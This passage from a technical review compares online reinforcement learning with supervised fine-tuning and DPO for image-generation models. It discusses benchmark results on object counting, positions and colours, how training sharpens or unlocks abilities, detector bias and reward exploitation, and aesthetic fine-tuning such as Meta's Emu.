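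Fan and colleagues also trained with online RL on larger sets of prompts. The average ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with 104 captions of COCO photographs, and from 0.13 to 0.58 with 183 prompts from DrawBench, a varied set of test prompts. They did not train an SFT model on either set, so their evidence that online RL beats SFT comes from four short prompts, each with its own fine-tuned model.

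### Fresh images or a different update

Black and colleagues found DDPO better than repeated reward-weighted regression in tests that covered many prompts at once. The prompts named 398 kinds of animal when the reward was file size and 45 when it was the aesthetic score.

The methods differed in how often they generated new images as well as in how they updated the model. DDPO generated 256 images, used them for four updates and then generated new ones. Reward-weighted regression generated 10,000 images and made 400 updates before generating more. After each method had scored 50,000 images, DDPO had collected new data about 195 times and reward-weighted regression five times.

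Black and colleagues tested how much fresh images mattered by varying the number of images that reward-weighted regression collected in each round. At one extreme, it collected them all from the base model, as Lee and colleagues had done. Smaller, more frequent rounds raised the reward up to a point and then lowered it. Reward-weighted regression did not reach DDPO's plateau at any setting. Fresh images therefore explain some of DDPO's advantage, and the different update seems to explain the rest.

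Every round had 400 updates, regardless of how many images it contained. With a batch size of 128, that is about five passes over each image in a round of 10,000 images and about 51 in a round of 1,000. Overfitting in the smaller rounds could easily cancel the benefit of fresher data, so fewer updates in those rounds might have brought reward-weighted regression closer to DDPO.

Liu and colleagues separated the source of the images from the update more cleanly in an appendix to *Flow-GRPO*. They used the same group size for every method and changed how the model learned from the group:

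- SFT trained on the image with the highest reward.
- Reward-weighted regression trained on all the images, with weights from a softmax over their rewards.
- DPO trained on the best image and the worst.
- Flow-GRPO trained on the advantages of all the images.

The first three methods each had an offline and an online version. In the offline version, the base model generated all the images. In the online version, Liu and colleagues replaced the generating model with the current model every 40 steps. They ran the comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, once with PickScore as the reward and once with the GenEval reward.

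Flow-GRPO did best by a clear margin on both tasks. Online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO and online SFT. It uses the same update rule as offline DPO, so its advantage over that method comes from fresher images. Online SFT had equally fresh images and also learned from the best image in each group, but the obvious difference is that DPO learns from the worst image too. Fresh data and negative examples therefore each seem to help, at least with these rewards.

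SFT improved as training went on, but reward-weighted regression did not, possibly because its weights barely favoured the better images. In the wolves example, an unscaled softmax over rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75 gives weights of 32%, 25%, 19% and 25%, so the model would train on something close to its own unselected images. A sharper softmax would favour the correct image more strongly, so the poor result may be due more to the weights than to reward-weighted regression in general.

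Flow-GRPO's lead over online DPO is harder to explain, because several differences between the methods remain. Flow-GRPO learns from the whole group of images instead of two, and it uses the probabilities of the actual sampling steps. It also generates each group with a recent version of the model, while the version generating online DPO's images could be almost 40 training steps out of date. Liu and colleagues did tune the KL strength of DPO, the runner-up, and found that training collapsed when it was too small.

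AWM, a later method by Xue and colleagues, matches Flow-GRPO's GenEval score without using sampling-step probabilities, so reaching that score does not require them. But AWM does give negative weights to below-average images, and Zheng and colleagues found that DiffusionNFT's rewards collapsed without its negative term. Both results suggest that negative examples are an important part of the update.

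SFT cannot gain this advantage just by letting some weights go negative, because the loss can then fall without limit. ImageReward scores can fall below zero, so after adding the constant, Fan and colleagues had to set any weight that was still negative to zero. Otherwise, their SFT training could fail. AWM's KL penalty and DiffusionNFT's positive weights guard against the same problem.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) estimates how much of RL's advantage over SFT comes from fresh data, although it tests a language model rather than an image model. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the text equivalent of best-of-n SFT, on an artificial counting task, with the hypotheses and success criterion fixed before training. On selected prompts, GRPO led by 10.9 percentage points. Three rounds of fine-tuning on fresh samples recovered 3.2 of those points, or about 30%.

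The other 70% may not all come from the update, since GRPO refreshes its data far more than three times. The researchers also expected better prompts to help fine-tuning, but fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower on the selected prompts than on the full mixture. They used one small model, one kind of task and three runs per method, so the 30% may not carry over to images. But the direction of the result agrees with Black and colleagues, who found that repeating the imitation on fresh samples closes only part of the gap.

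### A million and a half prompts

The largest comparison is in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), by Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues at Pinterest and MIT. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on about 1.5 million prompts from real users, with ImageReward as the reward. Their method was a policy gradient much like DDPO's, with some ordinary training on web images added to keep the model from exploiting the reward. They also reimplemented four other methods and trained each until its reward levelled off or training broke down.

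The table gives ImageReward scores on held-out prompts from the same collection, DiffusionDB, and on PartiPrompts, a benchmark of over 1,600 difficult prompts. The last column ranks the methods by human raters' preference.

| Method | Source of the images | DiffusionDB | PartiPrompts | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | | 0.170 | 0.414 | |
| Reward-weighted SFT | Base model | 0.438 | 0.624 | 2 |
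| RAFT (repeated filtering) | Current model | 0.338 | 0.504 | 5 |
| ReFL (reward gradient) | Current model | 1.290 | 0.832 | 4 |
| DRaFT (reward gradient) | Current model | 0.818 | 0.632 | 3 |
| Policy gradient | Current model | 0.845 | 0.731 | 1 |

Reward-weighted SFT achieved 40% of the policy gradient's improvement over the base model on DiffusionDB and 66% on PartiPrompts. So the advantage of online RL was considerably smaller on prompts unlike those used in training, at least by this score.

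ReFL's results show the risk of ranking methods by the reward they trained on. It had by far the highest ImageReward on both sets of prompts, but raters placed it fourth of five. Zhang and colleagues found that its images had too much detail and a fine, grainy noise, which the reward model evidently scored highly. Reward-weighted SFT had a lower ImageReward than both ReFL and DRaFT, though only slightly lower than DRaFT on PartiPrompts, yet raters ranked it above both. The comparison of DDPO with reward-weighted regression and the appendix to *Flow-GRPO* rank methods by the training reward, so neither could have shown such a reversal.

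For the human ranking, five people judged each pair of images on 400 prompts. Each pair had one image from the policy gradient model and one from another model. The judges' instructions drew on the annotation guide for ImageReward and, in most cases, prioritized an image's fidelity and beauty over its match to the prompt. The result therefore shows that online RL made more appealing images, but it is weaker evidence that online RL got more of the requested objects right.

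To test that separately, Zhang and colleagues built over a million prompts that pair two objects, such as "an apple next to an avocado", and used an object detector's average confidence in the two as the reward. On objects from the training prompts, the base model scored 0.094, reward-weighted SFT 0.152 and the policy gradient 0.221. On objects left out of those prompts, the scores were 0.102, 0.136 and 0.231. Both methods' gains extended to new objects, and online RL stayed well ahead. The evaluation again used the training reward, which measured how confidently the detector found both objects, but not their positions.

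RAFT's results complicate the case for training on fresh images. RAFT trained on samples from the current model but did worse than reward-weighted SFT, which used only images from the base model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking variety of the images that RAFT generates for itself. Xu and colleagues had seen the same decline over three rounds.

Part of the cause may be a technical problem that Black and colleagues had found earlier. When they sampled with classifier-free guidance but trained only the prompt-conditioned prediction, the results of repeated filtering worsened quickly after the first round. They attributed this to the guidance no longer suiting the changed network, which then produced worse images for the next round. Training the combined, guided prediction fixed the problem. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether the same change would fix RAFT.

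The order of the baselines also depends on the reward. Another experiment rewarded models for spreading portraits evenly over four skin tones. On portraits of people in various occupations, the base model's distance from an even spread was 0.556. Online RL with a policy gradient again did best, reducing the distance to 0.453, but this time RAFT's repeated imitation of fresh images came close, at 0.464. The distance after reward-weighted SFT was 0.562.

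### Comparisons by other teams

In every image experiment above that compared online RL directly with SFT, the team that developed the winning RL method also ran the baselines. Such teams usually know their own method best. Fan and colleagues tuned SFT with some care, and Black and colleagues fixed the guidance problem for the competing method. Zhang and colleagues mostly took their baseline settings from the original implementations, and those settings may not have suited a different base model and 1.5 million prompts.

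*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* leaves DPO-style methods out of its experiments and calls for controlled comparisons of online and offline training. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison between GRPO and DPO in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*. They proposed no new training method, though their study builds on an earlier one that used DPO.

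The comparison used Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model that generates an image as a sequence of discrete pieces called tokens, much as a language model writes text. It computes an exact probability for each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the image. DPO can therefore use the image's exact probability, whereas with a diffusion model it has to use the denoising error instead.

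Both methods trained on the same 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of complex scenes with several objects. GRPO generated four images per prompt as training went on. For DPO, the model generated the same number beforehand, and the highest- and lowest-scoring images formed a pair. Tong and colleagues repeated this with several rewards, including two models of human preference, two vision-language judges and the benchmark's own scoring tools. They then tested the models on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, whose short prompts look quite different. Scores are out of 100:

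| Reward | T2I-CompBench: GRPO | T2I-CompBench: DPO | GenEval: GRPO | GenEval: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS (human preference) | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| ImageReward | 49.76 | 55.67 | 79.26 | 77.67 |
| UnifiedReward (vision-language judge) | 48.01 | 53.91 | 80.99 | 80.03 |
| Fine-tuned vision-language judge | 53.11 | 55.10 | | |
| T2I-CompBench's own tools | 50.01 | 57.81 | 79.44 | 78.86 |

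Offline DPO scored higher than online GRPO with every reward on the benchmark that supplied the training prompts, by 5 points on average. On GenEval, GRPO scored higher with all four rewards that Tong and colleagues tested, but only by about 1.3 points on average, and DPO with HPS or ImageReward scored slightly below the original model. Training on stored data therefore still produced large gains on familiar kinds of prompt, but the gains from online training carried over slightly better to GenEval.

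This contradicts the appendix to *Flow-GRPO*, where GRPO beat DPO by a wide margin on the task it trained for. Two differences in the set-up may matter. DPO had exact image probabilities here, which it lacks on diffusion models. GRPO had groups of four images instead of 24, which makes its estimate of the average reward much rougher. The smaller groups also remove most of GRPO's advantage in the number of images it can learn from, since DPO ignores only two images in a group of four. Tong and colleagues found that generating more images per prompt was an efficient way to improve GRPO on the training benchmark, which fits this explanation. But they did not test it directly, and the base models differ in too many ways to settle the question.

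They also ran DPO in several rounds, each time with new pairs from the updated model. More rounds gave the best results on T2I-CompBench but eventually hurt performance on GenEval. Fresh data can thus make a model specialise further in its training prompts. The experiments that measured only the training reward could not show this. The study has no SFT model, so it compares online with offline training only for methods that also learn from bad images.

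GRPO also does not always keep its advantage on other tests. *STAGE* (2025) reports that plain GRPO on Janus-Pro, with the GenEval score as the reward, tended to collapse during training. On other sets of prompts, the trained model scored below the original on some measures of image quality. Adding a bonus for varied choices by the model made training more stable and improved the images.

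## Counts, colours, positions and combinations of objects

Skills that a benchmark averages together can differ widely. Before any further training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium almost always drew a single requested object, but it put two objects in the requested positions only about a quarter of the time. Online RL improved both skills. The model may now do reliably what it used to do only with a lucky seed, or it may draw arrangements that hardly any seed produced before. The difference matters to a developer choosing between SFT and RL, because SFT on the base model's own images needs correct images, which are easy to collect only if lucky seeds are fairly common.

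### Flow-GRPO's results by skill

Liu and colleagues report these GenEval scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The last two columns come from a separate run, in which the training prompts named 60 kinds of object and the test prompts named 20 others:

| Skill | Before | After Flow-GRPO | Unseen objects, before | Unseen objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
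| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The trained model matched GPT-4o on colours and beat it on every other skill, although it had the advantage of training on GenEval's own checker.

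Position improved most, but it also had the largest share of the training prompts, 7 in every 17. These scores therefore can't show whether position is easy to teach or the model just practised it most. The colour score rose by only 11 points, with one prompt in 17, but it also had less room to improve.

The counting prompts in training asked for two, three or four objects. When Liu and colleagues asked for five or six, the base model succeeded 13% of the time and the trained model 48%. Training evidently improved counting beyond the numbers practised, but the trained model still got more than half of the larger counts wrong.

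Most of the improvement carried over to 20 kinds of object that the training prompts never named. The largest drop was in position, which scored 0.84 on these objects compared with 0.99 on the standard test. The unseen objects may also be harder to place, so lack of training on them may not explain the whole gap.

Some of the 32-point overall gain may come from producing images that are easier for the detector to recognise. Kamath and colleagues found that people accepted 77.0% of GenEval images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger model from the same family, while the detector accepted 69.6%. If the gap was similar for the Medium model, learning what the detector recognises could account for roughly seven points, leaving most of the gain intact.

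### Sharpening and unlocking

Zhang and Liu measured how much of this gain was already available in the base model's own images. They also ran their 32-image test of the base model on the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint, which had not been trained on any of the 553 GenEval prompts. Both models used the same seeds and a deterministic sampler, so any difference between their images from the same seed comes from the training.

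Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ images is correct. If $m$ of $n$ images are correct, an unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, a prompt with 4 correct images out of 32 has a pass@8 of 0.70. For each skill, Zhang and Liu then looked for the smallest $k$ at which the base model's pass@k reaches the success rate of a single image from the trained model. This $k$ is how many base-model images one image from the trained model is worth.

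Their rule requires the exact number of each object, so it is stricter than GenEval's official rule, which allows extra objects outside the counting task. On the same images, the official rule gives 0.64 before training and 0.94 after, close to the published scores, while the strict rule gives 0.51 and 0.91.

| Skill | One image correct, before | One image correct, after | Base samples needed to match | At least one of 32 correct, before | At least one of 32 correct, after |
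|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | more than 128 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Zhang and Liu call the pattern in the top four rows sharpening. The base model could already draw a correct image for 347 of the 353 prompts in these skills, and RL made correct images common. One sample from the trained model does as well as 4 to 10 from the base model, while pass@32 barely changes. Because there were almost no new prompts left for RL to solve, the result does not prove that RL can only sharpen these skills.

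The strict score for single-object prompts rose from 0.84 to 0.98, even though training included none of these prompts. Under the official rule, the score rose only from 0.98 to 1.00. The model had mostly stopped adding surplus copies of the object, presumably because of its training on other prompts.

Three colour prompts still scored zero after training. The base model draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy on every seed, and the detector labels the toy "teddy bear". When Zhang and Liu re-scored their sampled images against that label, all of them passed. A person might well accept a purple toy bear too, so this failure is partly an error in the checker.

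On position prompts, training did much more than make the base model's occasional successes more frequent. Zhang and Liu call this effect unlocking. On the 31 prompts that the base model had failed in all 32 attempts, 93% of the trained model's images were correct. Across all 100 position prompts, a single image from the trained model was correct 94% of the time, while the base model produced a correct image for only 89% of the prompts, even with 128 attempts at each.

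The most telling evidence comes from grouping the prompts by how often the base model had solved them. The table gives the trained model's success rate for each group:

| Correct images from the base model, out of 32 | Position prompts | All other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 3–8 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 17–32 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On position prompts, how often the model succeeded before training hardly affected the result. On the other skills, prompts that started with no successes lagged behind, as expected if training only made existing successes more frequent. Some groups are small, with 16 prompts in the top right cell and 15 in the cell below it, but the contrast is too large for group size to explain.

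The base model may already have been able to produce an image that training is said to unlock. When Zhang and Liu drew 128 samples per prompt, it solved 20 of the 31 position prompts at least once. It never solved the other 11, so its success rate on each is probably below 2.3%, but not necessarily zero. Training made rare or unseen successes routine, and whether a prompt counts as unlocked depends on the number of samples drawn.

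Attribute binding shows both sharpening and unlocking. Eight samples from the base model match one from the trained model, as in sharpening, but pass@32 also rose from 0.90 to 0.98. The trained model solved nine of the ten prompts that the base model had never solved, though its average success rate across the ten was only 0.24. The official rule classes the skill as sharpened, because the base model had failed six of those ten prompts only by including an extra object. Position counts as unlocked and the other skills as sharpened under both rules.

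Results for written text are similarly mixed. Zhang and Liu used 200 prompts to test a separate Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained to write text on signs. The share of images with every character right rose from 0.19 to 0.64, and pass@32 rose from 0.79 to 0.97. Pass@32 rose by 0.11 for strings of up to 13 characters and by 0.26 for strings of 17 or more, where the base model had more room to improve.

### Why position prompts behaved differently

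To satisfy a position prompt, a model must draw two objects and arrange them as requested. On the 31 prompts that it had never solved in 32 attempts, the base model drew each object exactly once in 28% of its 128 samples. It arranged the objects correctly in 5% of those images, compared with 48% on the other 69 prompts. After training, the share arranged correctly on the 31 prompts was 98%.

For "a dog right of a tie", the base model drew a dog wearing a tie, and for "a book above a laptop", it drew a book lying on the laptop, often hiding it. The trained model drew the two objects apart on a plain background. This matches the first prompt better, but the improvement on the second is less clear, since many people would say that a book lying on a laptop is above it. GenEval requires a minimum distance between the centres of the two objects' bounding boxes, and Kamath and colleagues note that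 its rule also tends to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the boxes overlap. The trained model has therefore learned both where to put objects and how to display them for a detector. Zhang and Liu collected no human judgements, which could have separated these two effects.

The base model was weakest on "left of" and "right of". When it drew both objects, it arranged them as requested 21% of the time for each phrase, compared with 62% for "above" and 45% for "below". A model that ignored the phrase and placed the objects side by side in random order would be right about half the time, so the 21% suggests that the base model often did not place them clearly side by side.

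Zhang and Liu explain the difference between position and the other skills by separating what a prompt can teach about itself from what it can teach about other prompts. Within one prompt, GRPO can only compare the images in the group. The reward they found in the released code has these levels for a position prompt:

| Reward | Image | Share of base model's images | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
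| 1 | Both objects once, arranged as requested | 15.7% | 94.3% |
| 0.75 | Both objects once, arranged differently | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| 1/3 | One object missing or doubled | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| 0 or less | Two or more counting errors | 21.7% | 0.5% |

If no image in a group has the correct arrangement, the model can therefore learn from that group to draw each object once, but not where to put the objects. The model also cannot widen its search on such a prompt, because the amount of noise in each sampling step is fixed and training can change only which images the noise leads to. A language model, by contrast, can learn to spread its probability over more possible words.

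Help has to come from other prompts, which is possible because one network serves them all. To first order, an update on prompt $c$ changes the log-probability of a sampling path $\tau'$ for another prompt $c'$ by

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau' \mid c')^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta J(c)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi_\theta$ gives the path's probability and $J(c)$ is the expected reward on $c$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, success on one prompt makes success on the other more likely. Suppose the base model generally pays too little attention to the words "left of". An update that corrects this for a cup and an umbrella should then also help with a cow and a laptop, even if no image of the cow and laptop has yet been right.

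On this account, unlocking requires a weakness that many prompts share, some successes to learn from, and enough of those prompts in the training mix. Position meets all three conditions. The base model succeeded on 16% of images, and position prompts made up 41% of the training samples and 62% of the distinct prompts. The purple bear doesn't meet them all, because its failure comes from how the model interprets one phrase, which learning about other prompts does not correct. The KL penalty also discourages a change of interpretation, and a checkpoint trained without it did draw the bear as an animal.

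The counting results show that sharpening needs far less variety in prompts. Counting prompts made up 29% of the training samples but only 160, or 0.5%, of the distinct prompts, because there are few ways to combine a number with an object. Those 160 prompts were enough to raise the counting score on new prompts from 0.55 to 0.94.

The explanation fits the results, but Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients align. In the public checkpoints, position also had more training prompts and more room for improvement than the other skills, and either could have contributed to the result.

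### Training on some objects and testing on others

To see when each effect appears, Zhang and Liu trained their own models on a single GPU, with groups of 8 images instead of 24. The training prompts used 60 kinds of object and left out 20 others.

Training on all skills with about 14,000 images raised the share of correct images from 0.51 to 0.56 on the 322 official prompts that were not in the training set. On every skill, two samples from the base model were enough to match one from the trained model. Almost all of the gain came from prompts that the base model could already solve.

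Another run used only position prompts and lasted longer. The columns on never-solved prompts cover those on which the base model had failed in all 32 attempts:

| Images used in training | All prompts, both objects practised | All prompts, neither practised | Never-solved prompts, both practised | Never-solved prompts, neither practised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
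| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

Sharpening came first and helped equally with objects the model had practised placing and those it had not. Unlocking came later, mainly with practised objects. Prompts with one unpractised object did no better than prompts with two.

Practice with the objects mattered more than practice with the exact prompt. Of the 59 test prompts with two practised objects, 50 had appeared in training and nine had not, and both sets scored 0.53 after 78,000 images. The model therefore had not memorised answers to particular prompts. But scores for unpractised objects improved less, so it had not learned "left of" as a general rule either.

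These findings come from one training run with 13 never-solved prompts in the practised group, and the run stopped improving after 78,000 images for reasons Zhang and Liu could not identify. The 20-object test by Liu and colleagues suggests that most of the skill carries over with more training, since the position score on unseen objects reached 0.84.

### Choosing among several images instead

Where the base model already succeeds with some seeds, a developer can leave it untouched, generate several images, and keep the one the checker scores highest. Zhang and Liu calculated how much of Flow-GRPO's gain this would recover. They credited each prompt with the base model's pass@k, but never with more than the trained model's own success rate:

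| Images to choose from | Position | The other five skills | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 41% | 90% | 73% |
| 32 | 63% | 97% | 85% |

Choosing among eight images is nearly as good as RL for counts, colours and object presence, but much worse for positions. Position prompts account for 35% of Flow-GRPO's total gain, so the average for all prompts doesn't describe either position prompts or the other prompts well.

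The calculation assumes that a checker is available whenever someone uses the model. This is easy for GenEval's templated prompts, because the program that writes each prompt also records which objects, colours and positions to look for. A user's own prompt has no such record, so a vision-language model would have to work out the requirements and check each one, and its mistakes would reduce the benefit. Selection also requires eight generations and eight checks for every image delivered, while a trained model needs one generation.

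The same detector picks the images, supplies the RL reward and grades both results, so the comparison between selection and training is fair in that respect. However, errors in the detector can inflate both figures, and Zhang and Liu's 90% might not hold if people judged the images. Their result does agree with an earlier finding by Lee and colleagues, based on human ratings, that choosing the original model's best images gave most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

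A developer can also combine the two. Flow-GRPO's changes are a small set of added weights, which Zhang and Liu scaled down to test intermediate strengths. At half strength, only 59% of single images for position prompts were correct, but 96% of the prompts had at least one correct image among 16, compared with 60% without the added weights. A partly trained model with a good checker could therefore get nearly all of these prompts right.

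### What this implies for supervised fine-tuning

Zhang and Liu did not train an SFT model, so the following estimates for SFT are inferred from their measurements. A network that learned perfectly from best-of-8 filtering would match the base model's pass@8 with a single image. On the five skills other than position, it would achieve about 90% of Flow-GRPO's gain without a policy gradient.

Real networks fall short of this. Liu and colleagues compared SFT on the best image in each group with Flow-GRPO, using the same base model and the GenEval reward, and SFT did clearly worse. Correct images were available for almost every counting and colour prompt, so a lack of good examples is unlikely to be the main cause on those skills. A more plausible cause is how SFT uses the examples, in particular that it doesn't push the model away from bad images.

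SFT looks less promising for position, where single images are rarely correct, but sampling many images per prompt could still give it a large and varied set of correct arrangements. Flow-GRPO's training set had 20,588 position prompts. If the base model does as well on these as on the test prompts, sampling 32 images for each would yield at least one correct image for about 14,000 prompts. This would require generating about 660,000 images and discarding nearly all of them.

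It is unclear whether the model could then solve the remaining prompts. The shared-parameter account does not depend on a policy gradient, so fine-tuning on correct images of a cup and umbrella might also help with the cow and laptop. Echo-4o's results show that supervised training can teach position when the images come from a stronger model. The base model's own correct images are less varied, because they over-represent "above" and "below" and the pairs of objects that it already arranges well. To settle the question, one could fine-tune the model on the 14,000 prompts and count how many of the never-solved test prompts it then gets right.

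A developer using a filter should also discard prompts with no correct image, because even the best image for a hard position prompt often has both objects in the wrong places.

### Carrying over to other tests

Liu and colleagues also tested the model trained on GenEval prompts on T2I-CompBench++, whose objects and relationships differ a good deal from GenEval's:

| Skill in T2I-CompBench++ | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
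|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in two dimensions | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in three dimensions | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The gains carry over and are largest on the skills the model was trained on. The score for two-dimensional position nearly doubled, and the score for number rose by eight points. Scores for three-dimensional position and shape, which were not training targets, rose by less. The texture score fell slightly, and the score for non-spatial relations hardly changed.

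This test is only partly independent of GenEval. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *UniGenBench++* that the T2I-CompBench family also uses object detection to score positions and numbers. A model that learned to display objects clearly for one detector would probably score better with another, so some of the gain on these two skills may again come from clearer display of the objects.

Newer benchmarks replace detectors with vision-language models and ask for more in each prompt. GenEval 2 asks for up to seven of an object, adds "in front of" and "behind", and includes actions such as one animal chasing another. A typical hard prompt asks for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which contains seven requirements. Kamath and colleagues had people judge each requirement separately. The last column below adds a rough calculation of how many prompts would be entirely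 right if every requirement were equally hard and errors occurred independently:

| Model | Requirements met | Prompts entirely right | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8% | 14.3% | 12% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0% | 15.3% | 11% |
| Bagel | 71.7% | 16.0% | 15% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0% | 26.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 31.0% | 36% |

These scores are for the original prompts, without a language model expanding them first. A model that meets 84% of requirements can still get many images wrong, because missing any one of a prompt's seven requirements is enough to fail it.

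The last column bears on a claim by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of how image models handle negation, counting and spatial relations. They report that models accurate on each skill alone fail badly when a prompt combines them, and attribute this to severe interference between the skills. On GenEval 2, independent errors nearly explain the low scores. The calculation is too crude to rule out interference, because some requirements are much harder than others. Qwen-Image, for instance, gets 99% of objects right but only 60% of positions.

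Vatsa and colleagues also argue that the attention mechanism in these models is fundamentally unsuited to discrete logic. Flow-GRPO's results count against the strong form of that argument, at least for simple prompts. It raised scores for counting two to four objects and for positioning two objects to 0.95 or higher without changing the architecture of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its result for five and six objects was weak, so the architecture may still limit counting at higher numbers.

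The automatic GenEval 2 score for a prompt is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a vision-language model gives to each requirement, so it differs from the share of prompts that are entirely right. If three requirements get 0.9 and one gets 0.3, the score is 0.68, though a person would mark the image wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 by this measure and 31.0 by human judgement.

Models do better on UniGenBench++. It has 600 prompts, each in English and Chinese and in a short and a long form, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether each image meets every requirement. A version of OpenAI's image generator listed as GPT-4o-1.5 scores highest of the 44 models in the main table, with 95.7 out of 100. Google's Nano Banana Pro follows with 94.0. FLUX.2-dev is the best open model at 85.7, and Qwen-Image scores 82.6.

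These scores measure requirements met, so they are comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's 84% on GenEval 2, not its 31%. Wang and colleagues report that ten leading models average 90.3 for attributes, which include number and colour, and 90.1 for layout. The averages are lower for prompts that combine concepts in unusual ways (86.3) and for those that need logical reasoning (74.4). On a harder subset, chosen based on where weaker models failed, the group's overall average falls from 86.1 to 74.7. The judge agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 86% of the requirements checked, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

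Neither of these tests includes the Flow-GRPO checkpoint, so they do not show whether its GenEval gains carry over to longer prompts and newer judges. UniGenBench++ does include both Bagel, which scores 68.2, and Echo-4o, a version of Bagel fine-tuned on GPT-4o's images, which scores 74.1. On short English prompts, they score 59.9 and 69.1. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's images therefore improved results on a benchmark whose prompts and judge are quite unlike GenEval's.

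A similar test of an RL-trained model would need a judge that had no part in the training. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports GenEval 2 scores from both the official judge and a second vision-language model that answers the same questions. Comparing the two scores would reveal gains that appear only under the judge used in training. The image models in these tables are no longer the newest, since *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for frontier models, already cites OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-2.5.

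## Aesthetic quality

Any method for improving the look of images depends on somebody's taste, because even careful people often disagree on whether a picture is beautiful, and no detector can settle the matter. They will nearly always agree on whether it shows four wolves. Supervised fine-tuning reflects the taste of whoever chose the example images, and online RL reflects the taste of those whose ratings or votes were used to train the reward model.

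The LAION aesthetic predictor was trained on ratings in which the top images were mostly artwork, as Black and colleagues note. Training on its score may therefore push a model towards painting even when the user wanted a photograph. Preference models such as PickScore, which combine beauty with prompt accuracy, inevitably also learn the annotators' cultural preferences and biases, according to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026).

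### A few thousand chosen images

The best-known case for SFT is Meta's Emu (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a model pre-trained on 1.1 billion captioned images and then fine-tuned on only 2,000. Automatic filters first cut billions of candidates to 200,000, using signals such as aesthetic scores and numbers of likes. Trained annotators reduced these to 20,000, and specialists in the principles of photography picked the final set. The specialists looked for balanced composition, light from an angle, vivid colours, uncluttered backgrounds and a compelling story. They avoided monochrome pictures, which people who prefer black-and-white photography would have included.

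Training used batches of 64 for up to 15,000 updates, or up to 480 passes over each image. Dai and colleagues stopped while the loss was still falling, because longer training overfits and the model begins to lose concepts it had learned.

Five annotators compared each pair of images, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the pre-trained model, without seeing the prompt. On 1,600 prompts from PartiPrompts, they found the fine-tuned model's image more appealing 82.9% of the time and the pre-trained model's 15.4% of the time. On 2,100 prompts based on real use, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%. Fine-tuning also improved how well images matched the prompt, perhaps because people wrote the 2,000 fine-tuning captions by hand. On PartiPrompts, the fine-tuned model's image was the better match 36.7% of the time and the pre-trained model's 21.0%, with the rest ties.

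Dai and colleagues suspect that the pre-trained model could already make beautiful images but did not do so reliably. On this view, fine-tuning sharpens an existing ability, much as Flow-GRPO did for counts and colours. Their test of smaller sets fits the idea. It measured how often annotators preferred the model's images to those of Stable Diffusion XL, a strong public model at the time:

| Hand-picked images used | Preferred to Stable Diffusion XL |
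|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% |
| 100 | 60.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% |

The first 100 images brought most of the gain. A model can hardly learn from so few images how every kind of subject looks at its best, but it can learn which of its existing styles to favor.

### How many images are enough

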